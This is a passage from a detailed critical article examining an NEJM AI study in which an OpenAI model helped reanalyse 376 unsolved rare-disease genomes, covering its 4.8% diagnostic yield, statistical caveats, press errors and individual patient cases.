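It is reasonable to use scores to decide which candidates to review first, but the scores can also influence the verdict. Many ACMG/AMP criteria require judgment, such as whether an experiment is reliable enough to earn four points. A reviewer who has seen a score of 82 may be more generous than one who has seen a 25. A reviewer may also dismiss a correct candidate too quickly because the model gave it a low score.

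Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested how readily physicians notice that an AI is wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as much less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each patient's outcome right after deciding whether to treat.

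The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. Afterward they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, but the average ratings were about 70 and 51.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors still rated it at about 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when both ratings should have been zero. The AI did not cause all of that error, since people often credit a useless treatment when many patients get better anyway. But only the labels could explain the gap between the two groups.

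Other research has had similar results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians made substantially worse decisions when the AI's advice was wrong and often couldn't tell good advice from bad. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. It also found cases of too much skepticism, in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake.

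The Boston reviewers were better able to judge the AI's answers than the doctors in the Viñas experiments, who knew nothing about the disease and could not investigate the AI's reasoning. The reviewers could open the papers the model cited, and they knew the tool was experimental. Viñas and colleagues suggest that research training and an "experimental" label might each make people more willing to question an AI. But the Boston team had just watched the model solve most of its test cases, which could easily make them trust it too much on the unsolved ones.

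Laboratory confirmation offers little protection against this kind of error. In the invented case, a certified laboratory would correctly find the missense variant in the girl's DNA even if no one had noticed that the experiment was about a different variant. A better safeguard would be to hide the scores and have one reviewer classify each variant before reading the model's argument.

The risk of the model swaying the reviewers was greater when they classified a variant for the first time. If other laboratories had already classified a variant as pathogenic, that part of the judgment did not depend on the model. OpenAI does not say how many of the 18 diagnoses relied on a new classification.

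## What the reanalysis found across 376 cases

Of the 376 cases, 18 met all four conditions for a diagnosis, a yield of 4.8%. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., NEJM AI, 2026) gives the yield for each group with a 95% confidence interval.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
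| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8% to 16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7% to 40.5% |
| **Total** | **376** | **18** | **4.8%** | **2.9% to 7.5%** |

### How much chance could have changed the results

The early psychosis group had the highest yield, but also the widest interval because it had only 15 patients. With one more or one fewer diagnosis, its yield would have been 20% or 6.7%.

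Two diagnoses in 15 early psychosis cases don't establish whether the method's true success rate in such cases is closer to 5% or 30%. At 5%, a group of 15 would produce at least two diagnoses about one time in six. At 30%, it would produce two or fewer about one time in eight. The interval runs from 1.7% to 40.5% because the result would be unlikely at rates outside that range. At 1.7%, two or more diagnoses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at 40.5%, two or fewer would be just as rare.

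The table doesn't show that early psychosis cases are the easiest to solve, because the neurodevelopmental group's interval lies entirely within the psychosis group's. It does show a lower rate for sudden deaths than for neurodevelopmental cases, since the sudden death interval ends at 3.6% and the neurodevelopmental interval starts at 4.9%.

These intervals allow only for chance, not for the possibility that the team picked cases that looked easier or harder than the rest of the backlog. OpenAI does not explain how the team chose the cases. If the 376 were typical of the 2,000 or so families at the Manton Center who still lack a diagnosis, the same method would solve about 96 of those families' cases, or between 58 and 150 allowing for chance. But the backlog may contain a very different mix of diseases.

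### Why the groups differed

OpenAI says this is because some groups were more likely than others to have a single-gene cause. *The 100,000 Genomes Pilot on Rare Disease Diagnosis in Healthcare*, a British study of first-time diagnosis, supports this explanation. Among the 2,183 patients with results, the diagnostic yield was 35% when a single-gene cause seemed likely and 11% when the causes seemed more complex.

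Single-gene causes are common in neurodevelopmental conditions. According to *Approach to Cohort-Wide Re-Analysis of Exome Data in 1000 Individuals*, exome sequencing finds a cause in 30% to 50% of patients, and researchers are still linking new genes to these conditions. Neuromuscular diseases also often have a single-gene cause, but Beggs specializes in them and his laboratory had already solved most of its congenital myopathy cases, so the remaining cases were probably unusually hard.

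A sudden death may have no single-gene cause, and if it does, there are often few symptoms and no parental DNA to help find it. The psychosis result is more surprising because earlier exome research at the hospital had produced few firm answers. However, one of the two psychosis diagnoses was a missing piece of a chromosome, a kind of change that the hospital's microarray study had already found to be fairly common in these patients.

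The total number of diagnoses depends heavily on how many cases came from each group. The sudden deaths made up 53% of the cases but only 11% of the diagnoses. Without them, the team would have solved 16 of 176 cases, or 9.1%. If 200 of the 376 cases had been neurodevelopmental and 100 had been sudden deaths, with the same yield in each group, the team would have made 27 diagnoses, a yield of 7.2%, without any improvement in the model.

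For this reason, 4.8% is a poor guide to what another hospital should expect. The first row of the table is a better guide for a clinic that mostly sees children with developmental delay, although the true rate for that group could plausibly be half or nearly twice the rate shown.

### The seven rediscoveries

OpenAI says that seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. This can happen if, for example, a family enrolls at the Manton Center and later gets a diagnosis from a new test at another hospital, but nobody tells the center.

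By OpenAI's count, only 11 of the diagnoses were new to everyone, or 2.9% of the 376 cases (confidence interval roughly 1.5% to 5.2%).

Jaech and colleagues' abstract is less clear. It lists rediscoveries under "secondary outputs", separately from the 18 diagnoses, which could mean that the seven were additional and the team found 25 in total, or 6.6% of the 376 cases. But the abstract also calls the 18 "new local diagnoses", which could include diagnoses that were new to the Manton Center but already known elsewhere. OpenAI, which helped run the study, states that the seven are part of the 18, so 11 is the more likely number.

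OpenAI doesn't say which groups the seven belonged to or how many of the seven families already knew their diagnosis. If all seven were neurodevelopmental cases, that group's yield of new diagnoses would fall from 10% to 3%.

Brownstein thinks rediscoveries are important for patients. When a new treatment appears, "we can find the patients right away" and put them first in line, she said, according to *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News story. A research center can't do that for a patient it still lists as undiagnosed, and its analysts may keep working on a case that another clinic has already solved.

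The rediscoveries are also useful evidence about the model. In each one, the research team's answer matched one that outside specialists had reached separately. The team did not know these answers when it wrote the prompt, so it could not have adjusted the prompt to fit them. But the outside laboratory may have submitted the variant to ClinVar, in which case the patient's table given to the model would have marked it as pathogenic.

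The center might have found these seven more easily by writing to every family to ask whether another doctor had made a diagnosis, or by requesting recent test reports from other hospitals. Neither method would have helped with the other 11.

### Was 4.8% a good result?

Brownstein told NBC News that almost 5% "doesn't sound like a lot" but was a huge number given how often specialists had already analyzed the cases.

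Other teams' reanalyses have solved anywhere from 2.7% to 33% of their cases. The pooled yield of 10% in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* has a confidence interval of 6% to 13%, so the Boston result is probably somewhat below average. The 9.1% yield without the sudden deaths would be close to the average. Two of the four groups also have a closer match elsewhere:

- For neurodevelopmental conditions, the authors of *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination* found a cause in 5.9% of patients and cite earlier reanalyses that added 5% to 12%. The Boston figure was 10%.
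- For neurological and neuromuscular diseases, *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* gives a yield of 11.6% among 3,788 European families, some of whose cases local experts reviewed alongside the central reanalysis. The Boston figure for neuromuscular disease was 6.6%.

Microsoft's Talos, a conventional program, had a similar yield of 5.1%. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*, it also recovered 90% of known diagnoses in testing, compared with 94% and 79% for o3 on its two main sets of solved cases. The two tools worked on different patients, so these results don't establish that they are equally good, but a yield of about 5% may not have required a language model.

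A study that excludes rediscoveries should be compared with the 2.9%, not the 4.8%.

### The missing comparison group

The Boston study can't show how many of the 18 diagnoses depended on the model, because nobody reexamined the same 376 cases without it. Since the earlier analyses, researchers had published new findings, the team had prepared a clean file for each patient, and the model had searched the literature. Any of these could have led to a diagnosis.

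The number of cases a human reviewer would have solved depends partly on how recently someone had last checked them. Beggs told OpenAI's July 2026 panel that in many cases the center had examined the data years ago, using what was known then, and had not had a chance to go back. Brownstein, however, told NBC News that the hospital routinely checks patients' genomes against newly identified disease genes but often finds nothing. If those checks were thorough, they should already have caught the easy cases, which would make the 18 diagnoses more impressive, but almost any competent review might have solved a few if many files had gone unreviewed for years.

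The published result of 18 diagnoses doesn't show how many cases geneticists would have solved by reviewing all 376 without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had solved 14, including 12 of the 18. The model would then have added six diagnoses and missed two. If they had solved only three, the model would look far more valuable.

Other methods might also have solved cases that the model had little chance of solving. *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate project on six families whose cases remained undiagnosed after extensive testing. Specialists met every week for a year and could use long-read sequencing, RNA sequencing and optical mapping, which uses images of very long DNA molecules to find large rearrangements. They reached a reportable diagnosis for three families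 and found strong candidates for two more. One of the three diagnoses was a deletion of 119,000 bases in the muscle gene *TTN*, a kind of change that can easily be absent from a table of small variants.

That 50% yield isn't comparable with the 4.8% from the reanalysis. The researchers selected families who seemed to have a single-gene disease and whose relatives' DNA was available, and they put far more work into each case. They also warn that six families are too few to estimate a general yield. Still, some of the 358 cases that the model left unsolved may need a different test rather than better analysis of the data they already have.

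A fair trial would give the same cases to the model, existing software and geneticists working as they normally do, each without access to the others' answers. Jaech and colleagues call for such comparisons in future studies.

### Time, cost and false leads

OpenAI says the researchers did not measure time saved, cost, clinicians' effort, work caused by false leads, or changes in patients' care. It is therefore unclear whether the method is efficient, and efficiency is the main practical argument for using it.

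The model took six to 10 minutes per case, not counting the time people spent preparing the files and checking the candidates. At two to six candidates per case, they would have had about 750 to 2,250 to consider, or between 42 and 125 for each diagnosis. OpenAI has not published the actual number of candidates.

How much work that is depends on how quickly a specialist can reject a bad candidate. Laurie and colleagues' reviewers spent about 43 minutes per patient using conventional software. At that pace, one person would need about 270 hours to review 376 patients. To finish sooner with the model's help, a reviewer would have to average less than 21 minutes per candidate if there were 750 candidates, or about seven minutes if there were 2,250. A specialist might reject a variant with too few reads in seconds, but could need an afternoon to reject a wrong candidate supported by a good argument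 and six real papers.

Older software had already shortened the lists of variants that analysts had to review. In *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, a program reduced each patient's list to a median of 11 variants, from 121 with the laboratory's manual method. An experienced analyst reviewed 48 of these shorter lists and found six potential diagnoses, or around 88 variants per potential diagnosis. That is within the estimated range for the Boston study, although a potential diagnosis is easier to reach than a confirmed one. The Boston candidates also came with a written argument, which may have made them quicker to check, or slower if the argument was persuasive but wrong.

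Brownstein said the team was still investigating many of the model's other suggestions. Some may prove correct once more patients or experiments provide evidence. A full count of the candidates that did not lead to a diagnosis would separate the unresolved ones from those that reviewers rejected outright. It would also include any that failed at a certified laboratory, since those cost the most.

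The researchers did not track what happened to patients after the diagnosis. A diagnosis can lead to a treatment, a drug trial or a test for a sibling, but many rare diseases have no treatment. Finding out how often a diagnosis changed anything would require following all 18 families for months or years.

### Errors in press reports

The NBC headline refers to 18 children. Two of the 18, both from the sudden death group, had died. Many of the others are now adults, as Anthony notes in the ABC News story, because their illnesses began in childhood and stayed unexplained for so long.

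Anthony's story has three mistakes. It calls the model "newly developed", but the team used an existing OpenAI product, o3 Deep Research, with a new prompt and new patient files. It says the team reviewed the genetic data of 18 patients, which makes it sound as though the model solved every case it received. It also names the journal as the New England Journal of Medicine, but the study appeared in NEJM AI, a separate journal about artificial intelligence.

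The Independent also left out the total of 376 cases. A moderator on the health information forum HIFA complained that the newspaper had "hyped" the study, and pointed out that 18 out of 376 is less impressive than 18 out of 18 (Najeeb, 2026, *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*).

OpenAI published a figure of more than 40 diagnoses in a May 2026 article about the hospital's wider use of its products. That is a separate count, and the NEJM AI study supports only the 18 diagnoses.

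## Individual patients and what the model noticed

OpenAI describes six individual cases, most in only a sentence or two. It names one patient, a woman called Kyra. It does not always make clear whether a case is one of the 18 diagnoses.

| Gene or region | Patient's group | One of the 18? |
|---|---|---|
| *HSPB8* (Kyra) | Neuromuscular | Yes |
| *CDK13* | Neuromuscular | Not stated |
| Deletion at 22q11.2 | Early psychosis | Almost certainly |
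| *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* | Not stated | Probably |
| *TTN* and *SRPK3* | Not stated | Probably |
| *S1PR1* | Neurodevelopmental | No |

OpenAI implies that the deletion and the two pairs of genes were diagnoses, though this is less certain. It describes them just before the *S1PR1* case, which it introduces with the phrase "In addition to diagnoses".

### Kyra and *HSPB8*

When Kyra was nine, her mother noticed the first sign at a karate class, where Kyra could no longer sink as low in her stances. She was also slowing down at soccer practice and walking and running on her toes. By 13 she needed a wheelchair and a ventilator. Her condition has since leveled off, but almost 20 years of tests and treatment did not reveal the cause.

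The researchers eventually traced it to a frameshift variant in *HSPB8*. Her diagnosis is a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a group of diseases in which clumps of abnormal protein build up in muscle fibers. A genetic counselor called her about a week before her 28th birthday. She was 28 when Anthony wrote about her in June 2026, so the call came no earlier than June 2025.

*The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025) explains that HSPB8 and several partner proteins recognize damaged proteins and either refold them or mark them for destruction. In muscle, HSPB8 and its partners help remove damaged parts of the Z-disks, the plates that anchor the contracting filaments.

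A frameshift usually shortens a protein, because the new grouping of bases soon produces a stop signal by chance. The *HSPB8* frameshifts that cause muscle disease lie near the end of the gene and lengthen the protein instead. The normal stop signal is a group of three bases, so a shift can hide it. In an invented example, a gene ends in GCC ACC TGA, where TGA means stop, and the next bases are CAG. If the first group loses a C, the cell reads GCA CCT GAC AG, and none of these groups means stop. The cell keeps adding amino acids until it reaches another stop signal.

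*Molecular, cellular, and clinical aspects of myofibrillar myopathy* (Zhou, Marchesi and colleagues) reports that the known frameshifts add about 20 or about 50 amino acids, depending on how far the grouping shifts. In *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy* (2025), Tedesco, Peric and colleagues made one of the longer proteins in laboratory-grown cells that resemble motor neurons. The protein formed clumps that also trapped normal HSPB8 and its partners, and the cells became worse at clearing damaged proteins.

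Researchers still disagree about whether clumping fully explains the disease. *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders* reports that patients with two of the shorter extensions had 40% to 60% less HSPB8 in their muscles and no sign of the altered protein. A shortage of HSPB8 might therefore cause their illness, but mice with no HSPB8 do not develop the muscle disease, which makes this explanation less likely.

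### Why *HSPB8* was hard to match to her illness

Kyra's symptoms began around 2007. Researchers had linked *HSPB8* to an inherited nerve disease in 2004 but did not link it to muscle disease until 2016, when she was an adult or close to it. Most of the muscle patients they described over the next few years had become ill as adults, many around 40.

A case that began in childhood was not published until 2024. Institut de Myologie's *A mutation in HSPB8 leads to axial and proximal myofibrillar myopathy* (2025) summarizes the Chinese team's report on an 18-year-old whose legs began to weaken when she was about six. She had a stiff, curved spine and could breathe out only 62% of the expected volume of air. Genome sequencing found a de novo frameshift mutation in *HSPB8*.

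The three patients in Tedesco and colleagues' study also fell ill early. An American man had trouble running from early childhood, which he and his doctors attributed to flat feet. Two large gene panels later found six variants of uncertain significance. Researchers found the *HSPB8* frameshift only after they sequenced his genome and his parents'. He had inherited it from his mother, who had a milder form of the disease. A British woman could not do sit-ups as a child and had heart muscle disease by the age of four. A Serbian man first noticed weakness in his legs before he was 20 and died in his thirties, after his breathing and then his heart stopped.

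Databases lagged behind these reports. The US National Institutes of Health runs a rare-disease information center called GARD. Its entry on Kyra's disease, *Myopathy, myofibrillar, 13, with rimmed vacuoles*, gives the typical age of onset as the second to third decade of life and states that the disease does not involve the muscles used for breathing. Kyra fell ill at nine and was on a ventilator by 13, so an analyst who relied on that summary could reasonably have ruled the gene out. Yet the entry's symptom list, which comes from OMIM, includes respiratory insufficiency as a frequent feature. Rashed and colleagues note that OMIM created a separate entry for the muscle disease only around the beginning of 2025.

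OpenAI suggests that Kyra's case may widen the range of illness known to result from *HSPB8*. It does go beyond what doctors knew when she was a teenager, but by the time the study appeared, others had begun to describe the pattern her illness fitted. Zhou and colleagues count at least 24 affected people in 11 families. Those with the shorter extension fell ill at 19 or later, while the four original patients with the longer one fell ill in childhood or their teens, often with severe breathing or heart problems.

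Kyra resembles the second group, but OpenAI has not published her exact variant, so it is unclear whether hers adds the longer ending. OpenAI also does not list the papers the model cited. The model's training data ended in June 2024, so it would have needed a web search to find the Chinese case. The 2025 paper may have come out too late to help.

Her diagnosis met the study's four conditions, including confirmation by a certified laboratory. OpenAI does not mention whether either parent carries the variant or whether a muscle biopsy showed the expected clumps. Both would matter because, unlike in many other genes, a frameshift in this gene is not automatically harmful. Tedesco and colleagues counted their patients' variants as likely to stop the gene from working, although their experiments point to clumping instead. This makes little practical difference for the two patients with confirmed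 de novo variants, because without the eight points it added, each variant's score would fall from 14 to 6, which is still enough for "likely pathogenic".

OpenAI also lists a damaging variant in *CDK13* as a finding that may broaden the known features of a disorder. Doctors associate the gene mainly with a condition that combines intellectual disability, distinctive facial features and, in many patients, heart defects. The patient with this variant was in the neuromuscular group and did not fit that description well, but OpenAI does not give the patient's symptoms.

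The *CDK13* disorder may affect muscle more than doctors realized, or the patient may also have a second, undiagnosed disease. More patients with the same combination could settle the question, as they largely did for childhood *HSPB8* disease, but OpenAI has reported only one so far.

### A missing piece of chromosome 22

One child in the early psychosis group had problems with the heart, the immune system, development and mental health. The variant table showed no obvious cause, but it contained a run of low-quality results on chromosome 22, and the model proposed that one copy of the chromosome was missing a piece at 22q11.2. This deletion causes DiGeorge syndrome.

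The usual deletion removes about 3 million bases and more than 40 genes, and roughly one baby in 2,000 to 4,000 is born with it. One of the missing genes, *TBX1*, helps form the thymus, a gland in which some immune cells mature, and the large vessels leaving the heart. Having only one working copy can disrupt both. Many people with the deletion also have learning difficulties, and about a quarter develop schizophrenia or another psychotic illness. All four of the child's problems are therefore consistent with the deletion.

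A table of small variants has no row for a missing piece of a chromosome, but the deletion can still affect other rows. Suppose the sequencing machine normally reads each position 60 times, 30 from each copy of the chromosome. Where one copy is missing, only about 30 reads remain. Fewer reads provide less evidence for a result, so the software may give those positions a lower quality score.

Comparing the child with the parents can also point to missing DNA. For example, if the mother has a G on both copies at some position and the father has an A on both, their child should have one of each. If the mother's copy is missing from the child, every read shows an A. Software that assumes everyone has two copies will record two A's, even though the mother has no A to pass on. It may then mark the result as an error or a de novo variant. One such position is weak evidence, but several in a row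 suggest that a whole stretch is missing.

A person with both copies intact may also have poor results near the site of the usual deletion, because the long, nearly identical sequences on either side of it make short reads hard to place. The same sequences make the deletion possible, because they can cause the chromosome to line up wrongly with its partner when the body makes eggs or sperm.

The model probably had few rows from the missing region, which makes up about a thousandth of the genome. A table of 1,000 to 10,000 variants would include, on average, between one and ten from it. The child's symptoms may have been the stronger clue. A model trained on text about DiGeorge syndrome could have produced it as a candidate diagnosis from the symptoms alone and then used the poor results as support.

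Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. OpenAI does not describe the analysis, but genome sequencing lets analysts count reads across the whole region, including the long non-coding stretches that exome sequencing skips. If the count falls by half at one edge, stays at that level for 3 million bases and returns to normal at the other edge, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

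The model made a good inference from data that did not list the diagnosis. Doctors could have made the same diagnosis without new science, because they have known about the deletion for decades. A chromosomal microarray, which the hospital had used in its earlier psychosis research, would normally detect it. OpenAI does not say whether this child had ever had one. If not, the oversight was a missing test, which a reviewer who had considered the symptoms together might have ordered.

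### Two genes in one patient

Although prompted for a single-gene cause, the model proposed two genes in some cases. OpenAI gives two examples, which differ in how the genes lead to disease.

In one patient, variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* together helped explain muscle and developmental problems. *LAMA2* contains the instructions for part of a protein that anchors muscle fibers to the material around them. When both copies are damaged, the fibers break down easily, causing a muscular dystrophy. *FOXP1* controls the activity of other genes, including many in the developing brain. Damage to one copy can cause intellectual disability, delayed speech and features of autism.

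This patient appears to have two separate diseases, either of which would have caused illness on its own. An analyst who found the *LAMA2* variants first might have stopped there, as the specialists did in a solved case from the early testing after finding one of two causes.

For the other patient, the model proposed that variants in *TTN* and *SRPK3* caused disease only in combination, a pattern called digenic inheritance. *TTN* is the gene for titin, an enormous protein that works like a spring inside muscle. *SRPK3*, on the X chromosome, is the gene for an enzyme that modifies other proteins in muscle cells.

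Ana Töpf and colleagues described this combination in *Nature Genetics* in 2024. Their patients had a progressive muscle disease that usually began early in life. Each had a damaging *SRPK3* variant and a damaging variant in one copy of *TTN*. Relatives with only one of these variants did not have the disease. The researchers looked for the combination in more than 76,000 healthy men and found it in none of them. They also bred zebrafish with changes in both genes, and the fish developed muscle disease.

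OpenAI calls the explanation "previously unrecognized", which can only mean unrecognized in this patient, because the combination had already been published. The paper appeared before the model's training data ended, so the model may have learned about it in training or found it on the web.

The usual ways of filtering variants work badly for a disease like this. Suppose a boy inherits the *SRPK3* variant from his healthy mother and the *TTN* variant from his healthy father. An analyst might reject the *SRPK3* variant because the boy's uncle has it and is well, and the *TTN* variant because the father is well. Both decisions would be sensible for a single-gene disease. For each son these parents have, the possibilities are:

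| What the son inherits | Chance | Effect on his muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither variant | 1 in 4 | None |
| Only the *SRPK3* variant | 1 in 4 | None |
| Only the *TTN* variant | 1 in 4 | None |
| Both variants | 1 in 4 | Muscle disease |

When one person has two separate diseases, relatives can have a different risk of each. If the *LAMA2* variants came from healthy carrier parents and the *FOXP1* variant was de novo, a brother or sister would have a one-in-four chance of the muscular dystrophy but would be unlikely to have the developmental condition. OpenAI does not report how either patient inherited the variants.

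The model's proposals were usefully not limited to one cause, but allowing two makes a false explanation much easier to construct. Variants in 500 genes form 124,750 possible gene pairs, some of which will match almost any set of symptoms by chance. The *TTN* and *SRPK3* proposal is more credible than most because other patients with the same pair were already known. *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* are each linked to their own well-established disease, so reviewers could judge the two separately.

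A digenic diagnosis is harder to fit into the study's rules because laboratories designed the ACMG/AMP criteria for variants that cause single-gene diseases, and the *SRPK3* variant is apparently harmless without the second variant. If this case is one of the 18, the reviewers must have found a way to classify the pair, but OpenAI does not describe how they did it.

### *S1PR1* and vitiligo

The most unusual proposal concerned a patient in the neurodevelopmental group with vitiligo, in which the immune system attacks the skin's pigment cells and leaves pale patches. The case was very old, around number 151 in the center's files. Brownstein told OpenAI's July 2026 panel that the patient also had high blood pressure in the lungs and transposition of the great vessels, in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are switched.

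The model picked out a deletion in *S1PR1* that removes 11 amino acids from the protein. The 33 missing bases are a multiple of three, so the cell still reads the remaining bases in the same groups of three and can make the rest of the protein. The effect depends on what the missing part did.

S1PR1 is a receptor, a protein on the surface of a cell that responds to a chemical signal from outside. It helps immune cells leave the lymph nodes and plays a part in blood vessel development. In the model's proposed explanation, the deletion changes the receptor's shape and signaling. This could both reduce pigment production and help immune cells persist in the skin, where they could attack the pigment cells.

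Brownstein's first reaction was "What? No." She then found that the model had come across a paper from about 2000 that recommended seriously considering *S1PR1* as a cause of vitiligo. The model had combined it with several other papers that described different steps in the pathway. She thought she or a motivated colleague could have found the same connection given unlimited time.

The idea that *S1PR1* might be involved in vitiligo was therefore about 25 years old. The suggestion that this patient's deletion could cause the condition was new, as was the detailed account of how it could do so.

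As far as Brownstein's and OpenAI's accounts show, no single paper found that people with a damaged *S1PR1* gene get vitiligo. The argument depends on a chain of findings, and each one adds a chance of error. Brownstein had tried to steer earlier models away from this kind of answer.

The patient could also have both vitiligo and a rare variant in an immune gene by coincidence, since vitiligo affects about one person in 100 and usually results from many genes together with other influences. The proposed mechanism would not obviously explain the patient's developmental condition, either. The receptor's role in blood vessels could conceivably link it to the heart and lung problems, but OpenAI's description of the hypothesis covers only the skin.

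OpenAI says the proposal, which is not one of the 18 diagnoses, needs experimental validation. Researchers could put the deletion into cells and check whether the receptor still reaches the surface and responds normally. They could also grow pigment cells with the deletion and measure how much pigment they make. Finding unrelated patients with similar variants and vitiligo would be stronger evidence. The case would be weaker if a healthy older relative had the same deletion.

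The follow-up began quickly because the scientist who first cloned *S1PR1* works in the building next to Brownstein's. She emailed him, he invited her over, and they are now studying the deletion together. Brownstein told Spichak that she hopes the work will lead to a new treatment. That would require the hypothesis to be right and a drug to correct the problem, and no one has shown either.

### What a diagnosis changes for a patient

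At the panel, Beggs said that only a small subset of patients get a specific therapy because of a genetic diagnosis. Every diagnosed patient gets a name for the illness, a community of people who share it, and some information about what to expect and the risk to future children.

Stav Rones, a software engineer and Manton Center research participant, described these benefits from experience. As a teenager who rowed and played baseball and basketball, he began to have pain and trouble with certain movements. His first diagnosis was wrong. It took three or four years to establish that the problem was neurological and at least five more to learn that it was genetic. OpenAI does not say whether he is one of the 18 patients.

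Knowing the cause helped Rones avoid activities that might harm him. He also found other people with the same disease. Beggs added that Rones could now contact a company developing a drug for it. For Rones, one of the most important benefits was being able to plan a family knowing the risks.

A diagnosis can also help a family get support outside medicine. Spichak describes Antony, a boy in Canada whose hospital used a different program to pick out children for genetic testing. He was diagnosed at 10 with Chung-Jansen syndrome, a very rare genetic disorder, and testing showed that his brothers and mother had it too. The family could then get help at school that it had been unable to get before.

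For the child with the 22q11.2 deletion, the main benefit may be better monitoring. For instance, the deletion can cause low blood calcium, which can trigger seizures but is easy to treat once a doctor thinks to test for it. OpenAI does not report whether this child's care changed.

Kyra's disease has no cure, and so few people have it that doctors know little about its long-term course. She told ABC News she had not expected an answer in her lifetime. The diagnosis gave her and her family some closure and put them in touch with others who have the disease. She also said researchers should be very cautious with AI, and that patients want to feel cared for and heard.

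She joined a very small patient community. Anthony, citing the patient charity Cure MFM13, gives a figure of 60 published cases of myofibrillar myopathy. That is too low for the whole group of diseases, which has more than a dozen genetic types, so it probably refers to the *HSPB8* type. It is still more than twice Zhou and colleagues' count of 24, perhaps because it includes people with other kinds of *HSPB8* variant. According to Rare Revolution Magazine, the charity runs a global patient registry, and two of its goals are to speed up drug development and support affected families. With so few patients, any future drug trial would probably have to recruit from several countries.

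The diagnosis also affects Kyra's care. Rashed and colleagues recommend regular checks of patients' breathing and screening for heart disease. Two of Tedesco and colleagues' three patients had severe heart disease, and an uncle of the third died of it in his fifties. Without a diagnosis, Kyra's doctors would have had less reason to look for a problem that might develop later and that they could at least try to treat. The disease is dominant, so any child she has would have a 50% chance of inheriting the variant.

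Several groups are working on treatments, though none is close to routine use. Some drugs raise the level of normal HSPB8 in laboratory cells. Another approach, reducing the amount of the harmful protein, did not improve movement or nerve damage in mice with the related nerve disease. In *Characterization of the frameshift c.515dupC knock-in mouse model*, Shmara, Weiss and colleagues (2026) gave mice one of the human frameshifts to study the muscle disease directly. They tested trehalose, a sugar that prompts cells to clear away damaged proteins, in these mice.

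## Outside experts' responses and the hospital's next tool

The first reactions from experts outside the study were favorable. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told NBC News that the results were "truly meaningful" and could help reduce the backlog of undiagnosed cases. Chunhua Weng, a professor at Columbia University, said that doctors must still check the model's results for accuracy. Radio Big Boy's *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (2026) reports both comments second-hand and gets Kyra's age wrong, so its paraphrases may be loose.

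Whether Rodman is right about the backlog depends on how long Weng's reviews take. If checking the model's candidates takes as long as searching for them, the backlog won't shrink. Brownstein told Anthony that the model lets her team spend its time reviewing data "rather than going down rabbit holes". She also said that "a human has to review everything that the AI does", so a hospital can reopen only as many cases as its reviewers can handle, however fast the model is.

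### Patients who reanalyze their own genomes

In the NEJM AI editorial *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory* (2026), Finlayson and Rehm expect more and more patients to reanalyze their own genomes with consumer AI, perhaps without waiting for a hospital to do it. They propose frameworks for protecting privacy, sharing data and having accredited professionals interpret the results. The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) summarized the editorial for its members.

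According to the society's summary, a general-purpose AI platform found new diagnoses in about 4.8% of unsolved cases "with minimal expert input". That phrase applies only to the six to 10 minutes in which the model worked alone. Specialists prepared the files and helped write the prompt beforehand, and they reviewed every candidate afterward, which is help a patient at home would not have.

If 376 patients each prepared a file as good as the Boston team's and ran the same model themselves, about 18 would find the true cause somewhere in the answer. Most of the other 358 would probably also receive a gene, an argument for it and a list of papers. Patients could not tell from the report alone whether it included the true cause. In practice, their files would often be worse, because many patients don't have their raw sequence data or their parents' DNA.

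There is still a good argument for letting patients try. In several of the Boston cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful. A patient who checked every year might find such an entry long before a center with 2,000 unsolved families reviewed the case again. Brownstein has some sympathy for patients who bypass their doctors. She told OpenAI's July panel that, in her family's experience, medical teams can block patients from taking part in research. For this reason, the Manton Center lets patients refer themselves.

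Each of the editorial's three concerns is a practical problem for someone using a chatbot at home:

- **Privacy.** US health privacy law binds hospitals and insurers, but it generally doesn't cover what people upload to a consumer app. A genome also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it.
- **Data sharing.** If one patient's finding stays in a private chat, no laboratory can use it to help a second patient with the same variant.
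- **Accredited interpretation.** Someone has to decide whether the variant meets the ACMG/AMP criteria and arrange a confirmatory test. If many patients bring AI reports to their appointments, clinics will need a way to decide which ones to investigate.

### OpenAI's disclaimer and the figure of more than 40

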